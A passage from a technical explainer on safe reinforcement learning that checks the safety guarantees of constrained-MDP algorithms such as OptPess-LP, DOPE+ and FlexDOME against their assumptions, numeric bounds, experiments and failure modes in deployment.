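Strictness raises the bound by the same factor in the last row as in the first two. The factor looks smaller in the last row because ρ is a margin per step there, while in the first two rows it is a margin on a total of up to H. Dividing that total by H gives a margin per step of ρ/H, so the factor H²/ρ² is one over the squared margin per step.

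The upper bounds in the last row require a condition on how much discounted values can vary, and the user must supply B, W and, for strict feasibility, a lower bound on ρ. Wei and colleagues prove that any algorithm for strict feasibility needs on the order of SAW/(ε²ρ²) samples in the worst case, even if it chooses its samples adaptively. Their lower bound for the part that depends on B covers only algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often, so an adaptive algorithm might do better when B is large.

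### Safe output and safe learning

Strict feasibility applies only to the returned policy. The algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang plans with optimistic costs, so its early episodes may exceed the limit, and the theorem bounds only their signed violation. In the ten-state environment, up to 500 million episodes may pass before the guarantee applies, ignoring constants. The returned mixture also includes those early policies, so a single policy drawn from it may be unsafe.

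A learner with zero violation avoids both problems. Every policy it plays is within the limit, so any one of them is safe to return. If its regret after K episodes is R, a policy drawn at random from the run falls short of π* by R/K on average. Under Zuo and Stradi's upper bound, this average is at most ε after a number of episodes of order

1/(ε²ρ²) + 1/(dρε),

leaving out S, A, H and logarithms. The first term is the same as for strict feasibility. Safety during learning adds only the second, which is the larger one when d is below ερ. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.01, the terms are 1 million and 100,000.

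The comparison is less favourable when the other factors are included. For fixed reward distributions, the growing term in the MA-OPS bound leads to order H⁶S²A/(ε²ρ²) episodes. This is HS times as many as the method of Liu, Li and Yang needs, or 100 times as many in the ten-state environment. The known lower bounds don't show how much of this difference is necessary. The safe learner also needs a baseline policy with a known margin.

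## Checking a claimed guarantee against its assumptions and numbers

A promise of "provably safe" learning can mean anything from a small average overshoot to no unsafe policy at all. A reader can find out which by asking six questions in order:

1. Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones in the violation measure?
2. Does the limit apply to expected cost or to the cost that actually occurs?
3. What must the user know before learning starts, and what else does the proof assume?
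4. How does the bound grow as the safety margin shrinks?
5. After how many episodes does the bound rule anything out?
6. Did the experiments run the algorithm that the theorem describes?

DOPE+, the pessimistic planner that starts from a known baseline, is a good example because its claimed guarantee is among the strongest. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) promise "no constraint violation in every episode".

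### What the claim covers

The formula for violation shows whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. For DOPE+, they can't, because the positive part is inside the sum over episodes. Table headings are less reliable. In a comparison table by Liu and colleagues, the "constraint violation" column lists 0 for OptPess-LP and a constant for OptPess-PrimalDual. The 0 means that every episode's policy is safe, whereas the constant bounds only a signed sum.

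The limit in DOPE+ applies to expected cost. In the paper's test environment, one action costs 1 each time the learner uses it, and the limit is 18 over 30 steps. A policy that picks this action with probability 0.6 at every step has an expected cost of exactly 18, so it counts as safe, even though its actual cost exceeds 18 in about 43% of episodes.

The user must supply a baseline policy and its exact expected cost in advance. The proof also assumes that the learner sees the true state, that it observes a noisy reward and cost after every action, and that the environment never changes.

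A theorem's failure probability can be a multiple of δ. The safety theorem for DOPE+ holds with probability 1 − 14δ, compared with 1 − 5δ for DOPE and 1 − δ for OptPess-LP. Yu and colleagues set δ = 0.01 in their experiment, so the guarantee holds with probability 86%, rather than the 99% a reader might assume. A user who wants 95% has to set δ to about 0.0036.

### When the bound becomes informative

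A regret bound is informative only if it is below HK, the largest possible regret. In the ten-state environment with four actions instead of five, S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and d = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term of the OptPess-LP bound, H³√(S³AK)/d, is about 63,000√K. This falls below HK = 10K once √K exceeds about 6,300, which takes about 40 million episodes.

Both theorems share an additive term that comparison tables usually omit, but here it is 400 million. The last column of the table uses a stricter test, which compares the guarantee with the regret of always playing the baseline. If the baseline earns 1 less per episode than the best policy, that regret is K after K episodes, so a guarantee above K doesn't show that learning is worthwhile.

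| | Leading term | Episodes until the leading term is below HK | Episodes until the full bound is below HK | Episodes until the full bound is below K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 63,000√K | 40 million | 100 million | 4.8 billion |
| DOPE+ | 6,300√K | 400,000 | 44 million | 550 million |
| Lower bound without a cost limit | 200√K | 400 | – | – |

The last row is the known lower bound of order H^1.5 · √(SAK) for learning without any constraint, which also holds when there is a constraint. DOPE+ is a little more than twice as fast as OptPess-LP when the additive terms are included, though it appears 100 times faster on the leading terms alone. At one episode per minute, 44 million episodes take 84 years.

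For a margin d up to 1, every episode count for the two algorithms grows as 1/d², so the 44 million episodes at d = 1 become 4.4 billion at d = 0.1.

An additive term may appear only in an appendix. The main theorem for DOPE gives a single term, which is 20,000√K here. In the proof, Bura and colleagues also include a term S⁴H⁹A/d², which is 4 × 10¹³ here. Dropping this term is correct as K goes to infinity, but the √K term exceeds it only after about 4 × 10¹⁸ episodes. With both terms, the bound stays above HK for the first four trillion episodes.

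The dropped logarithms can matter even more. The lemmas behind the DOPE+ theorem contain a logarithm to the third or fourth power. Restoring only the third power, with δ = 0.05, raises the 44 million to about 3 × 10¹⁵. A more careful proof could probably lower that power. The algorithm may also learn far faster than any of these figures imply, but the theorem is not evidence that it will.

### What the experiments tested

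Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE in an environment with three states and two actions. One action tends to keep the learner in its current state and brings no reward or cost. The other usually moves it to another state, always incurs a cost of 1, and earns between 1/3 and 1 depending on the state. Episodes had 30 steps, the cost limit was 18, and the stated baseline cost was 15. Over 200,000 episodes and five random seeds, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither algorithm violated the constraint.

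The plotted regret starts only when each algorithm's linear program first has a solution, so it omits the regret a user would incur during the earlier episodes on the baseline.

The theorem is of little use for this run. Its leading term is 3.1 million, about half of the largest possible regret of 6 million, but the additive term is 146 million. The printed cost penalty is a more serious problem. It includes a constant of about 4 × 10¹⁰ divided by the number of visits, which would add 196,000 to the estimated cost of a single step even if the learner had visited that state and action in all 200,000 episodes. No policy could then meet a limit of 18, so the learner would have played the baseline throughout. DOPE's penalty, in the form Yu and colleagues give, would also be too large, at more than 50 per episode. The description of the experiment doesn't mention any scaling, but both algorithms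 presumably ran with smaller penalties. If so, the absence of violations is evidence about less cautious algorithms than the ones in the theorems.

Bura and colleagues, by contrast, state that they used every algorithm's confidence intervals without scaling, and they averaged 20 runs. Their three-state circle environment favours DOPE because its transitions are deterministic, which makes DOPE's transition radius shrink as 1/n. OptPess-LP's radius shrinks as 1/√n in any environment. The second test, on media streaming, is better evidence because its transitions are random. The learner chooses between a fast and a slow service for a buffer of up to 20 packets, and may use the fast one at most five times in ten steps on average. DOPE again had lower regret than OptPess-LP. OptCMDP had the lowest regret but violated the constraint substantially. A seven-day inventory problem gave the same ranking.

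#### FlexDOME's tests

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME, the multiplier method with a shrinking safety margin, on randomly generated environments with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. They ran it for 80,000 episodes on each of five seeds and averaged the results. An action satisfied the constraint exactly when it earned no reward, so the two goals conflicted directly. The learner had to collect at least half of the highest achievable constraint value. In one version this threshold was fixed, and in the other the learner saw only noisy samples of it.

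With the noisy threshold, FlexDOME was the only method whose violation stayed near zero in each episode, so its cumulative positive violation levelled off. A plain primal-dual method and UOpt-RPGPD both oscillated, and their cumulative violations kept growing. With the fixed threshold, FlexDOME was again safer but had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing the regularisation from FlexDOME caused severe oscillations, which supports the explanation of why it works.

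Zuo and colleagues report that they multiplied the exploration bonus by 10⁻³ and the safety margin by 10⁻⁵. Without scaling, the theorem's formula gives a margin of at least 4,900 at the end of the run, although an episode's total can't exceed 5. The scaled margin was about 0.05. The unscaled margin would take at least 10²⁷ episodes to become small enough for the proof's main argument to apply. The flat violation curve is therefore a result about a tuned algorithm. Zuo and colleagues also found that a larger margin reduced violations and increased regret, so the learner's safety depends on the scaling factor. A good factor can be found safely in a simulator, but in a real environment the trial runs needed to find it could themselves be unsafe.

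#### What such tests can show

Simulations of this kind can rank algorithms in the environments tested and expose excessive caution, as they did for OptPess-LP. They can also reveal a mistake in the proof or the code, if the simulator meets every assumption and an unscaled algorithm still violates the constraint more often than its theorem allows.

A few runs without a violation are weak evidence that the failure probability is small. At 95% confidence, five such runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per run, and 20 with a rate of up to 14%. It takes 299 to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is at most 1%. A finite run also can't establish how regret grows in the long term, or how the algorithm would perform in the hardest environment, which a worst-case bound must cover.

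### Trials on robots

Algorithms with safety proofs ran on real robots in research trials in 2026. In the most detailed example, Wendl and colleagues used SOOPER to train a race car without breaking its cost limit. The test used a neural-network model, which the theorem doesn't cover. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics, and the car had delays in its controls and position measurements. With a delay, the next state also depends on earlier actions, which the theorem's model doesn't allow unless the state includes them.

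Vignola and colleagues also tested their sampling method on hardware, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) reports hardware experiments with a method for environments with random transitions.

Other roboticists do without this framework. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the robot safe with simple geometric rules, objecting that CMDPs and protective filters often need complex coordination between robots and special hardware. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that CMDP-based learning methods can't enforce safety at every time step and guarantee it only once learning has converged. It is right that a limit on an episode's expected cost doesn't enforce safety at every step. The claim about convergence is too strong, since the theorems for OptPess-LP and DOPE cover every episode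 from the first.

### How a guarantee fails in use

**An overstated baseline margin** can make the first mixture in S-OPS unsafe, as an earlier example showed. DOPE+ uses the stated baseline cost only to set the length of the baseline phase and the size of the reward bonus, so every episode stays safe if the baseline's true cost is below the limit. But the linear program may have no solution when the baseline phase ends, and the bonus may be too small to make the learner explore.

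OptPess-LP can get stuck on the baseline policy if the baseline's stated cost is too low. In the running example, the stated cost is 0.3, and the algorithm tries other policies only when the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below 0.4. If the true cost is 0.45, that never happens, and the user might mistake the unchanging behaviour for slow learning. Running the baseline alone is a quicker way to check the stated cost. If its average cost is 0.45, about 67 episodes are enough to reject 0.3 with 95% confidence.

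**Drifting transitions** can make the learner confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose an action has led to a dangerous state in 10% of 10,000 visits, and then a worn part raises the probability to 30%. After another 1,000 visits, the overall average is only 11.8%, with a 95% interval from 10.5% to 13.1%. The planner therefore treats 13.1% as the worst case when the true probability is 30%. The last 100 visits alone would reveal the change, because they give an interval from about 16% to 44%, entirely above the first. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends checking cost estimates, uncertainty bounds and return paths against current physical conditions before exploring further. If no available trial is then safe under these assumptions, the robot must stop exploring.

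**Unobserved costs** don't show up in the learner's data. If a sensor misses 30% of injuries, the risky action's true cost of 0.7 appears as 0.49. More data only narrows the interval around 0.49, until the learner plays the action in every episode and reports no violation. Only a separate source can reveal the error, such as an inspection of 100 episodes that finds about 70 injuries where the log has 49. Delayed costs are a particular problem for SOOPER, because it decides when to switch policies by adding up the cost so far.

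A learner can record zero violations and still cause harm if the constrained cost omits that harm. In Bura and colleagues' streaming test, the constrained cost is use of the fast service. An empty buffer, which can stall the video, counts only towards the objective. Zero violation therefore means the learner kept to its service budget, but viewers may still have had interruptions. If complaints rise while the measured violation stays at zero, the cost function is the first thing to examine.

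**Many deployments** make at least one failure more likely. A guarantee of 95% per run allows about five failures in 100 independent deployments, and the chance of at least one can be as high as 99.4%. The theorems don't limit how badly a failed run can go. A smaller δ makes the guarantee stricter and loosens the bounds only slightly, because δ appears only inside logarithms. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 deployments below 5%, a DOPE+ user would divide δ by 1,000, to about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. In the environment above, with a million episodes per deployment, this widens the 1/√n part of the confidence radii by about 13%. But a smaller δ reduces only the risk from unlucky data, so it doesn't help if all 1,000 robots have the sensor that misses injuries.
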